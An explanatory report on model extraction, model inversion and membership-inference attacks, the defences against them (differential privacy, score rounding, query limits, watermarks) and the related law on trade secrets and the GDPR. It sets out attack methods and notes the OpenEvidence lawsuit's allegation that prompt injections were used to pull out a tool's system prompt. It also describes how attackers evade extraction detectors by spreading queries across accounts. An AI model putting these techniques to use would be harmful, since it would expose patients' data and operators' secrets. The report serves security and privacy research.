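Model inversion searches for an input that a classifier associates strongly with one class. A face recogniser has one class per person. An attacker can start with a random image and keep adjusting its pixels to raise the probability of, say, person 17, until the image looks like that person. The same search on the hospital's classifier would produce the profile of a typical high-risk patient, not of a specific person. Model inversion therefore exposes individuals mainly when a class contains only one person.

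In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues used this attack to test whether copying a model first helps the attacker. The target model recognised 40 people from pictures of 10,304 pixels and had 412,160 unknown parameters. An attacker working through the API would have needed about 20,600 queries to reconstruct one face and about 800,000 to reconstruct all 40. The researchers instead used 41,216 queries to make a copy whose probabilities differed from the original's by about a thousandth, then ran the attack on the copy. The reconstructed faces looked the same as those from the original model.

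| | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One face, directly | 20,600 | 24 minutes |
| All 40 faces, directly | about 800,000 | 16 hours |
| All 40 faces, from a copy | 41,216 | about 11 hours |

Copying the model first took fewer queries than searching it directly only if the attacker wanted at least three faces. For two faces, a direct search would have taken slightly fewer. Copying did not make the faces any clearer, but it did make the attack harder to notice. A direct search chooses each query based on earlier answers, and the operator might recognise that pattern. The copying attack sent all its queries in one batch, and the attackers then searched for faces on their own computer.

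The target was easy to copy because it had a single layer. Copying a deeper network from its labels can take billions of queries, so an attacker who wants faces would do better to query such a network directly.

A copy can also be too inaccurate for some attacks on people. In the OLMo experiment, seeing a document once raised the probability of each of its tokens by only about 2% on average. A copy with errors larger than this could easily hide the difference between documents the model was trained on and those it wasn't. Distillation is even less likely to preserve a memorised phone number, because the student model learns only from the answers it receives, and the number may not be in any of them.

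Knowing even part of a model can help an attacker target users' prompts. A model's width limits how freely its logits can vary, which the attacks on OpenAI's last layers also exploited. Nazir and colleagues therefore need only slightly more log-probabilities per step than the width, because they can calculate the rest. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that this reduces the number from 100,277 to about 4,600. The width is a company's secret and identifies nobody, but knowing it lets an attacker target users' prompts with about a twentieth as many log-probabilities. If the weights are public, the attacker doesn't need to extract anything. Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team publish the weights of some models that they also offer online, so an attacker can practise on an exact copy.

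### Facts about groups, companies and books

Some information about training data, such as the group facts that property inference reveals, isn't about any one person. Carlini and colleagues mention a classifier trained on bitcoin logs, which could reveal whether the computers that produced the logs had been patched against Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws. That would help someone attack the computers but disclose nothing about their users.

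An outsider might infer from the hospital classifier's answers that 30% of the training patients had diabetes, which reveals little about any one patient. But if the outsider infers that all the training patients had HIV, membership inference becomes much more dangerous, because proof that a woman's record was in the training data would reveal her diagnosis.

Memorised text can also be sensitive without being personal. A password in a company's source code is secret but may not relate to any individual. A person's phone number is personal even if it is printed in a directory. A novel is neither secret nor private, though its author may object on copyright grounds if a model reproduces it. Liu and colleagues found in tests on Llama 3.1 8B that code and books were easier to extract than other kinds of text.

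A model's ability to reproduce a passage does not prove that the passage was in its training data. Liu and colleagues found that models could easily produce some passages they had not trained on. For example, a bank's standard letter may be so predictable that a model trained on other banks' letters can complete it.

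## Do defences against extraction also protect people, and the reverse?

A few defences help against both model extraction and leaks about people, but differential privacy, the strongest general protection for training records, leaves a model's weights as easy to steal as before. This suggests that the two are separate problems, since otherwise a defence against one would usually work against the other.

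### How differential privacy limits membership inference

Differential privacy uses random noise to limit how much any one record can change what a training process releases. The most widely used method, DP-SGD, caps each record's influence on every update to the weights, then adds enough noise to mask the influence that remains. Because of this noise, training twice on the same data gives different weights, and each possible result has a probability.

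Let *S* be the hospital's training data and *S*′ the same data without one woman's record. A training procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every pair of data sets that differ by one record and every set *O* of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(S)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S')\in O]+\delta$$

*Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) gives the definition in this form. Smaller values of ε, the privacy budget, mean stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, any result is at most 10.5% more likely with the woman's record than without it.

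The limit on membership inference follows directly. Suppose an insurer has a rule for deciding, from the finished model, whether the hospital trained it on the woman's record. Let *O* be all the models for which the rule answers "yes". If the training data included her record, the probability of a "yes" is the rule's true-positive rate. If not, it is the false-positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

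$$\text{true-positive rate}\le e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false-positive rate}+\delta$$

Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, use this inequality to compare the theoretical limit with real attacks. It assumes nothing about how the rule works, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. With δ close to zero, the largest share of members that any attack can detect is:

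| False-positive rate | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 7.4% | 54.6% | no limit |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.74% | 5.5% | no limit |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.55% | 29.8% |

At ε = 8 and 1% false positives, the formula gives a ceiling of 2,981%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. Large values of ε are still common. Vassilev and colleagues note that the 2020 US census release used an ε of 19.61.

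A large ε doesn't prove that a model leaks. Erlingsson and colleagues trained logistic regressions on shopping data and attacked them at a 5% false-positive rate. With ε = 1, the attack found 5.6% of members, well below the ceiling of 13.6%. With ε = 10, where the formula sets no ceiling, it found only 7.8%. But the attack was simple, and a better one might find more. ε is also only an upper estimate, and an older method of calculating it gave 8,421 for the model with ε = 10.

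The protection made the models much less accurate. The model with ε = 1 reached only 14% of the accuracy of a model trained without noise, and the model with ε = 10 reached 71%.

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained entirely with differential privacy (ε ≤ 2). The researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorised passages, even allowing for small differences, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised some. VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

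VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person. Some documents may appear in the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. If seven sequences are identical, or seven web pages contain the same person's phone number, the privacy budgets add up to 14, and the resulting limit on an attacker's success is useless at any ordinary false-positive rate.

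### A private model is still easy to copy

Suppose the hospital trains its two-feature logistic regression with differential privacy, and the noise changes the weights from 2 and −1 to 1.8 and −1.3. An impostor still needs only three queries to solve for the weights and the bias. The hospital added noise only during training, not to the answers, so the equations give exactly 1.8 and −1.3. With *d* features, *d* + 1 queries are enough.

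In an extreme example from Tramèr and colleagues, a training procedure ignores the data and sets every weight to zero. This is perfectly private, since no record can affect the result. But the model returns 0.5 for every input, so the log-odds are always zero and an attacker can easily recover the weights. Differential privacy protects the training data, not the model. Tramèr and colleagues suggested applying it to the parameters instead, so that answers would not distinguish a model from others with similar weights, but they left open how to do this.

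Conversely, an impostor who has the exact weights still cannot learn more about the woman's record than the limit allows. Any test the impostor runs on the weights is a rule applied to the finished model, and the inequality covers every such rule. Under this post-processing property, no calculation on the output of a differentially private procedure can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again.

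Google could therefore publish VaultGemma's weights without weakening its guarantee. If the hospital trained its classifier with ε = 1 and someone stole the weights, the hospital might lose its fees, and clinics might learn to manipulate their patients' scores. But an insurer with the weights could still detect at most 2.7% of the training set's members at a 1% false-positive rate. Differentially private training separates the security problem from the privacy problem. Without it, patients' privacy may depend partly on keeping the weights secret.

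The guarantee covers only the training procedure, and other parts of a system can undo it. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) tested the common practice of removing near-duplicates before training. The researchers planted 256 near-copies of one picture so that including or omitting the original changed which copies survived, which meant one record could affect 256 others. The attack showed that the true ε for the whole system was at least 7.5 when the calculated value was 1, and at least 22 when it was 3.

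A filter that stops a language model from reciting its training data can leak too. If the filter stops the model from completing a sentence it would otherwise complete easily, the sentence is probably in the training data. The same researchers added 1,000 private encryption keys to such a filter but did not train the model on them. By testing one token at a time, they recovered about 90% of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries for each. Differentially private training would not have helped, because the keys leaked from the filter.

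Differential privacy also does not stop a model from producing text that would be easy to predict even without training on it. As Liu and colleagues point out, it limits only how much training on a record can raise a text's probability. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, training on a private letter could raise its average probability from one in a trillion to at most 2.7 in a trillion.

### Rounding, hiding and blurring the scores

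Operators who want to protect a model usually start by changing the answers it gives. In the earlier example with weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, the hospital could round its scores to two decimal places.

| Query | Exact score | Rounded score | Log-odds from the rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 0.92 | 2.44 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | 0.38 | −0.49 |

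Solving these equations gives weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and a bias of 0.49, a close copy of the model. With more queries, the impostor can improve the copy. Bisection along the first axis shows that the rounded score changes from 0.62 to 0.63 at an input of 0.0054 and from 0.63 to 0.64 at 0.0269. The exact scores at these points must be 0.625 and 0.635, so their log-odds differ by 0.0429. Dividing this difference by the distance between the points gives a weight of 2. Rounding therefore makes the impostor send more queries but doesn't keep the exact weight secret.

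Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding scores to four or five decimals had no effect on their attack on multiclass logistic regression. Rounding to two or three made the copies worse, though still far better than copies made from labels alone. But for most of the classification trees they tested, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack, which relies on different leaves having different scores.

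Rounding does little to stop membership inference. If the hospital's classifier gives the woman's true outcome a probability of 0.8037, rounding it to 0.80 changes the loss by less than 0.005, whereas in the earlier example the average losses with and without her record in the training data differed by 1.3.

Returning only labels is a stronger measure. Tramèr and colleagues needed 50 to 100 times as many queries to extract a model when it returned only labels, and membership attacks that rely on scores no longer work. But some membership attacks need only labels. They change a record slightly and check whether the label changes. Models tend to assign higher confidence to records they were trained on, so it takes a larger change to alter the label. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) concludes that hiding or distorting confidence scores is not a viable defence against these attacks.

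For language models, withholding log-probabilities also helps with both problems. It blocks the cheap methods of measuring a model's width and the membership tests that need the probability of every token in a document. According to an April 2026 comparison by Liu and colleagues, the APIs for GPT-5 and Claude returned no probabilities, while those for GPT-4 and Gemini returned up to 20 per token.

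Text alone still reveals something about whether a document was in the training data. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) describes PETAL, which compares the words a model generates with the real words in a document and uses their closeness in meaning as a substitute for probability. On five open models, it did about as well as advanced attacks that use logits. This is a modest result, because logit attacks without a comparison model barely beat guessing in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) uses generated text to test whether the training data included a particular entity, which is broader than testing for a particular document. Withholding probabilities also doesn't stop a model from reciting a memorised phone number.

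Operators can add noise to the scores instead of hiding them. If the noise is different each time, an attacker can send the same query 100 times and average the answers, which reduces the error to about a tenth. MemGuard, a defence designed against membership inference, adds noise that misleads attacks based on scores. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* found that its attacks worked almost as well with MemGuard as without it. Noise in the answers therefore protects much less than noise added during training, which limits every membership attack.

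Researchers don't always distinguish between protecting a model's training data and protecting the model from being copied. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists a method called QUEEN among defences against training-data extraction, but QUEEN alters the answers to sensitive queries to spoil copies of the model.

### Query limits and the privacy cost of monitoring

A limit on queries hinders some attacks far more than others. Suppose the hospital allows each customer 50 queries a day. An impostor who needs 109 queries to copy a logistic regression would finish on the third day, while one who needs 106 billion to copy a small neural network would take millions of years. Reconstructing one face from the recogniser that Tramèr and colleagues attacked would take 20,600 queries, or more than a year.

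Query limits can protect people from attacks that need many queries, but not from those that need only one. If the hospital's API returns scores, an insurer may need only one query to find out whether the hospital trained on a particular woman's record. Label-only attacks used to need many queries per record, but *OSLO* (2024) proposes one that needs only a single query.

Detection systems look for suspicious patterns, such as many nearly identical queries or inputs unlike those an ordinary customer would send. Attackers can evade both these systems and query limits by spreading their queries over many accounts. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* reports that all the extraction detectors known in 2023 had this weakness because they examined each user separately.

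Pooling all users' queries, the obvious remedy, creates a new leak. The researchers tested another group's pooled detector, designed to catch attempts to fool an image classifier. It stored a fingerprint of every image and rejected any new image that was too similar to an earlier one. The researchers submitted 1,000 images as ordinary users, then resubmitted them as the attacker, mixed with 1,000 new ones. The detector rejected all the old images and none of the new ones, so the attacker could tell which of the 2,000 images other users had sent.

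They argue that a pooled extraction detector would have the same flaw. If the hospital used one to protect its model's weights, the insurer could submit the woman's details and see whether the query was rejected. A rejection would suggest that a clinic had already asked about her, even if her record had never been in the training data.

The hospital could flag suspicious queries silently instead of rejecting them, so the insurer would see no difference. But the hospital would still have to store the queries, which contain patients' details, and link them across clinics. Staff could misuse this log, or thieves could steal it. Commercial providers face the same conflict. OpenAI connected thousands of users to the distillation campaign of July 2026, which would have been hard to do by looking at each account separately.

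### Watermarks and proof of theft

Watermarking can help a model's owner prove that extraction happened, but it does not prevent it. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a secret set of inputs. If a rival's model gives the same answers to those inputs, it is probably a copy.

A watermark does not hide training records and might expose them further. Many watermarks consist of deliberately mislabelled examples that the model has to memorise. Researchers have shown that an attacker can make a model leak more about other records by planting mislabelled examples in the training data. *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (2023) therefore suggests that watermarks could have the same effect, but reports finding no study that had tested this. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) also lists the combination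 as unexplored.

In another method, dataset inference, the owner's proof depends on a privacy leak. The owner checks whether the suspect model responds differently to the owner's training records than to other records. If it does, it was probably derived from the owner's model. The owner tests many records together and doesn't need to identify any one of them, but the method works only if training records leave a detectable trace. Patients would want that trace to be as weak as possible, even though the hospital would need it to be strong enough to prove theft.

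### Explanations that leak the model and the data

Explanations of a model's answers can help attackers copy the model and can also reveal whose records were in its training data. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues review, adding counterfactual explanations raised the accuracy of membership inference on brain-wave recordings from 58% to 77%. The effect varies widely. Another attack based on counterfactuals identified 5.13% of training-set members at a 1% false-positive rate on one data set, but was close to guessing in several other tests.

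Explanations can also expose people whose records were never in the training data. For a linear model, a common type of explanation called a Shapley value gives each feature's contribution relative to an average patient:

$$\text{contribution}=\text{weight}\times(\text{patient's value}-\text{average value})$$

Suppose a leaked report shows that age added 0.6 to a patient's total. If the weight is 0.03 per year and the average age is 50, the patient is 50 + 0.6/0.03 = 70 years old. An attacker who has already extracted the weight has one of the numbers needed for this calculation, so protecting the model also helps protect the patient. Differentially private training does not help the patient, because it protects only training records. Oksuz and colleagues report that Luo and colleagues reconstructed customers' inputs from approximate Shapley values on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM.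 Restricting access to stored reports would address the risk from leaks more directly than limiting queries.

Only some parts of an explanation help someone copy a model. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined an existing attack that uses LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods that rank features by influence. By default, LIME also divides each numerical feature into four ranges and reports the edges of the range that contains the input. In tests on six data sets and five kinds of model, the rankings gave no consistent advantage over choosing features at random. LIME's range edges raised the copy's agreement with the target by up to 41 percentage points.

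But the edges are quartiles of the data given to LIME, not properties of the model. Magara and colleagues got similar improvements by calculating edges from the attacker's own data. They then built an attack that requests no explanations. For models with continuous features, its copies agreed with the target 7 percentage points more often than the original attack's copies did with edges, and 16.3 points more often than they did without edges.

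Withholding the edges therefore did little to protect the models. It might protect the data more, since a quartile of patients' ages describes the patients, though usually only as a group. The result depends on the attacker having similar data, receiving probabilities and knowing the type of model. It does not apply to counterfactuals or to explanations that reveal how steeply the score changes.

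Defences applied to a model's predictions don't protect its explanations. Oksuz and colleagues cite tests in which MemGuard distorted the scores but left the explanations unchanged, and membership attacks still scored between 0.872 and 0.885 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. One study altered the explanations themselves by clipping, masking and adding noise, which reduced membership leakage by between 46.5% and 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. A different study altered explanations to prevent copying, but this changed the accuracy of the attacker's copy by less than one percentage point.

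| Defence | Against copying the model | Against exposing people |
|---|---|---|
| Differentially private training | no guarantee | limits what anyone can learn from one training record, if ε is small |
| Rounding scores | slightly worse copies or more queries; stronger for some decision trees | little effect |
| Returning only labels or text | many more queries | stops attacks that need scores, but not label-only attacks or memorised text |
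| Adding noise to scores | more queries | little effect on label-only attacks |
| Limiting queries | stops expensive attacks, delays cheap ones | hinders long searches, but not a check on one person |
| Pooling users' queries to detect attacks | makes it harder to hide behind many accounts | can reveal what other users sent |
| Watermarking the model | helps prove theft afterwards | no protection, and possibly more leakage |
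| Withholding explanations | removes some very efficient attacks | removes one source of leaks about training records and users' inputs |

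## What does the law treat as a security breach, and what as a breach of personal data?

If an impostor works out the weights of the hospital's classifier, the hospital's right to sue depends mainly on trade-secret, contract and computer-misuse law. Its duty to notify a regulator or its patients depends mainly on data protection law, which applies only if the leak includes personal data.

### Can a secret survive if the answers reveal it?

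The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and that is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets a similar test. The hospital keeps its weights private and earns fees because others lack them, so the doubt is over how readily others could find them out. Neither law sets a cost below which information counts as too easy to find out. A court might decide that weights an outsider can copy for 15 cents, like those of Tramèr and colleagues' census model, were never a trade secret. It would be less likely to decide this about a commercial language model's width, which now costs far more to estimate.

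Trade secret law also doesn't protect against someone who obtains the secret lawfully, and US law expressly allows reverse engineering. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) compares this to taking a machine apart to see how it works, which is legal, unlike breaking in to steal the blueprints. Solving for weights from answers that the hospital sells looks more like taking the machine apart. But the impostor lied about being a clinic, and the US statute lists misrepresentation among the improper means of getting a secret. A genuine clinic that sent the same queries would have a better defence.

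Operators often forbid reverse engineering in their terms of service, but in the US this may not help them much under trade-secret law. Troutman Pepper Locke cites a 2012 ruling, *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel*, in which a federal court in California held that breaking terms of service does not turn reverse engineering into an improper means. In the EU such a clause could matter more, because the directive's preamble lets parties rule out reverse engineering by contract. The directive's rules cover studying and testing a "product or object", and it is unclear how they apply to a model that customers can query but never possess. The directive also exempts people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, which could protect an auditor who extracts and publishes the hospital's weight for being uninsured.

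US lawsuits over a medical AI tool came close to testing these questions. In February 2025 the tool's developer, OpenEvidence, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, for trade-secret theft, computer fraud, copyright circumvention and breach of contract. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of prompt injections (inputs written to make a model disregard its instructions) to obtain trade secrets, including the tool's system prompt. Pathway replied that prompting a model through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering, according to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*. Pathway also argued that much of the system prompt was already public, because anyone can see how the tool formats its answers and whether it shows its sources.

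No court ruled on these arguments. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the case in October 2025, after Doximity, another company it was suing, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence planned to pursue the allegations in the Doximity case, which was still before a Massachusetts court that November.

According to the legal guide Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a court could treat this kind of prompting as the breach of an existing duty, which is improper, or as something closer to reverse engineering. If courts took the second, more permissive view, operators might strengthen their technical defences, which would make secrets harder to extract and more likely to qualify for protection. Someone who calculates weights has a better argument than Pathway did, because the hospital sends out its scores on purpose,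 whereas OpenEvidence never meant its tool to recite its instructions.

### Contracts, computer misuse and the 2026 bill

A contract claim is simpler because the hospital only has to show that the customer broke a promise, not that the weights were secret. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so if the impostor sells the weights to a rival, the rival has broken no promise to the hospital. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* recommends combining contracts with access controls, trade secrecy and patents.

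Computer-misuse law fits extraction poorly because the attacker usually has permission to use the API. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court held that his improper purpose did not mean he had exceeded his authorised access. By the same reasoning, a customer who sends permitted queries for a forbidden purpose probably doesn't break this law, though someone who logs in with a stolen password probably does. The hospital's impostor, who obtained a real account under a false identity, falls between these two cases.

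The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise intentionally accessing such a system without right by infringing a security measure. Ordinary queries from a valid account don't infringe a security measure, but opening hundreds of accounts to get around a query limit might, if a court regards the limit as a security measure.

The U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in April 2026, aims to stop foreign adversaries from "extracting key technical features" of closed-source American models. According to LegisLetter's summary, *H.R. 8283*, the bill defines a model extraction attack as querying a model to replicate it or train a competitor while evading the owner's access controls. Measuring a model's width would extract a technical feature, but would not obviously meet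 that definition unless the attacker also meant to build a copy.

The bill would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, the day before the White House released a memorandum on foreign distillation of American models. It had not become law by July, when Maldonado (2026) supported its aim in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* but called for changes to avoid discouraging legitimate research. The bill would not help a hospital whose classifier a domestic competitor had copied.

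### The AI Act's duty to resist attacks

The EU's AI Act instead requires the companies that provide certain AI systems to defend them. Article 15(5) covers high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring or law enforcement. Their providers must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to several kinds of attack, including data poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and "confidentiality attacks".

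The Act does not define confidentiality attacks. Model extraction is an obvious example, and the Act's preamble lists membership inference among cyberattacks on trained models. A provider would therefore struggle to argue that Article 15(5) protects only its own secrets. The Act groups both attacks under cybersecurity, much as NIST groups both under privacy.

Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring. High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, has until August 2028, and the hospital's classifier might be in this group. Providers of the most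 powerful general-purpose models have had a separate cybersecurity duty since August 2025, and the Act's preamble mentions model theft in connection with that duty.

### When is a model itself personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. If a model's weights count as personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis for storing and using them, and a leak of the weights can be a personal data breach. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the weights, though it still applies to the patient details that clinics enter.

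The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, concluded in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. Such a model is anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood both that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model and that somebody could obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. This must be true for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

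The test is strict because it must hold for every person. The hospital's model would fail if a single parameter, such as the weight for a rare disease, revealed one patient's outcome, no matter how little the model revealed about everyone else.

The EDPB tells regulators to consider the cost and time an attack would take, the available technology, and any other information an attacker might have. Regulators may demand more testing of a public model than of one only employees can use, but they should also consider direct access to the model and the possibility of unintended disclosure. The hospital therefore can't show its model is anonymous just by putting it behind an API. It also has to consider what someone could learn after extracting or stealing the weights.

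The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant". A regulator might well accept differentially private training with ε = 1, because a positive membership test would then be weak evidence that any one patient's record was in the training data. With ε = 8, the guarantee would be too loose to show that the risk is insignificant, and the hospital would have to rely on tests against known attacks.

Five months earlier, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection had taken a very different view. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models store no personal data. A model breaks the name Mia Müller into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its parameters record only how often such fragments go together. On this view, people can demand to see a chatbot's inputs and outputs or have them corrected, but they have no such rights over the model itself.

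The argument about fragments is weak, because an ordinary text file also stores names as characters that mean nothing individually. Hamburg's better argument is that no key can turn a model back into its full training data, as a key can with an encrypted file. But a model can reveal something about one person without revealing all its training data. Al Sahili and colleagues, for example, recovered phone numbers from models fine-tuned on emails. The EDPB also says that information can relate to a person even when a model encodes it in a form nobody would recognise.

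Hamburg acknowledges that some fine-tuned models reproduce training data, but doubts that this matters legally. Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a way of identifying someone doesn't count if the law prohibits it or it would take disproportionate effort. Hamburg suggests that extraction attacks could be excluded on both grounds, because they require expertise and access to the original data to check the results, and getting around a developer's protections may be illegal.

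If trade-secret or computer-misuse law prohibits an attack, the operator could argue that its model is anonymous under data-protection law because nobody may lawfully attack it. A law meant to protect the hospital would then reduce its obligations to its patients. The EDPB weakens this argument by asking regulators to consider unintended third parties who gain access to a model, although it also counts legal safeguards as part of the context. Courts have not settled how much an attack's illegality should matter.

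The UK's regulator, the ICO, treats storing or using a support vector machine or a *k*-nearest-neighbour model that contains people's records as processing personal data. Giving someone such a model is a transfer of personal data. For other models, developers have to assess whether an attack could identify anyone. The ICO discusses these privacy attacks in its security guidance, but warns organisations not to confuse commercial security with data protection security. If a patient is entitled to an explanation of a decision, for example, the hospital can't refuse just because the explanation might help a competitor.

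### Personal data for whom?

Under a 2025 ruling by the EU Court of Justice, whether data are personal depends partly on who holds them. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and passed the comments to a consultancy. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the Court considered the comments to relate to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. But Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* notes that coded data are not always personal data, and that this depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned.

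The Court also held that the SRB's duty to inform people about the recipients of their data depended on the SRB's position when it collected the data, not on what the consultancy could work out later. The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data in the same way.

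The ruling's reasoning could also apply to AI models, although the case was not about them. Suppose the hospital's model stores a nameless record of a 57-year-old with diabetes who needed readmission. The hospital can identify the patient from its files, so for the hospital the record is personal data. An impostor who recovers the record may have no way to identify the patient, while an insurer with its own files might easily do so.

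In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the person. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that the member states' negotiating position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, so the definition has not changed.

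Other parts of the reform imply that models can contain personal data. A June 2026 draft of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) refers to sensitive data "memorised in the AI system or AI model". A developer that finds such data and can't remove them without disproportionate effort would have to stop the model from using them in its outputs or disclosing them. This would be hard to reconcile with Hamburg's view that the model contains no personal data to remove.

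### Three leaks from the hospital

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads, among other things, to unauthorised disclosure of personal data or access to it. Under Article 33, the hospital must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under Article 34, it must also tell the people affected if the risk is high. Anyone who suffers damage from a GDPR violation can claim compensation.

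| What the attacker obtains | Hospital's claim against the attacker | Patients' claims under the GDPR | Breach notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that reveal nobody | contract, perhaps trade secrets | none | none |
| Stored patient records | contract, perhaps trade secrets | against the hospital, the attacker or both | regulator, and patients if the risk is high |
| Proof that one woman was a patient | perhaps contract | the woman's, against the insurer and perhaps the hospital | depends on what membership reveals |

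If nobody can be identified from the weights, the hospital has suffered a commercial loss and doesn't have to notify anyone under the GDPR. But it needs evidence that the weights are anonymous, because the EDPB expects regulators to examine an operator's documentation before accepting that claim. A hospital that never tested its model would have trouble deciding within 72 hours whether to report the theft. Researchers may also later find a way to recover records from weights that seemed safe, and the hospital can't take the weights back.

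When an impostor recovers stored records, for example from a kernel model, the hospital's patients are much more likely to have a claim. The hospital might argue that no breach of security occurred, because the API worked as intended and the impostor only sent ordinary queries. That defence would be risky, because it implies that the hospital itself offered its patients' records to paying customers, and it would need a legal basis for doing so. The ICO's audit toolkit, *Information security and integrity*, treats resistance to model inversion and membership inference as a matter of security, which supports calling a successful attack a breach.

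The hospital may still not have to tell the patients. Health records are sensitive, but if they contain no names and the impostor can't identify anyone, the risk may be low. After the SRB ruling, it is unclear whether such a leak counts as a disclosure of personal data, since the records are personal data for the hospital but perhaps not for the impostor. The hospital would be unwise to rely on this, because it can't know who else will get the records or what other information those people have.

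An insurer that infers that a woman's record was in the training data of a hospital's model learns no trade secret. It might breach the hospital's terms of use, but the woman has the more serious complaint. The EDPB names membership inference as an attack that regulators should consider, and the ICO gives almost the same example, of a model trained on hospital records.

How serious this is depends on the hospital. If it treats the general public, the risk to the woman may be modest. If it is an HIV clinic, where membership amounts to a diagnosis, it would probably have to tell both her and the regulator. The Commission has proposed requiring organisations to notify regulators only when the risk is high, and extending the deadline to 96 hours, according to LexBlog (2025). The Council's June draft also contains the higher threshold, though organisations would still have to keep a record of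 every breach. Under that threshold, the HIV clinic would still have to report the leak, but the general hospital might not.

Many membership attacks give only weak evidence, and it is also unsettled how certain the insurer must be for its inference to count as a disclosure. The EDPB includes "probabilistic" extraction in its test, so the insurer doesn't need proof, but neither the EDPB nor the GDPR sets a threshold. The hospital may never have to decide this, because the insurer's query looks like any other and the deadline for a breach notice starts only when the hospital becomes aware of the breach.
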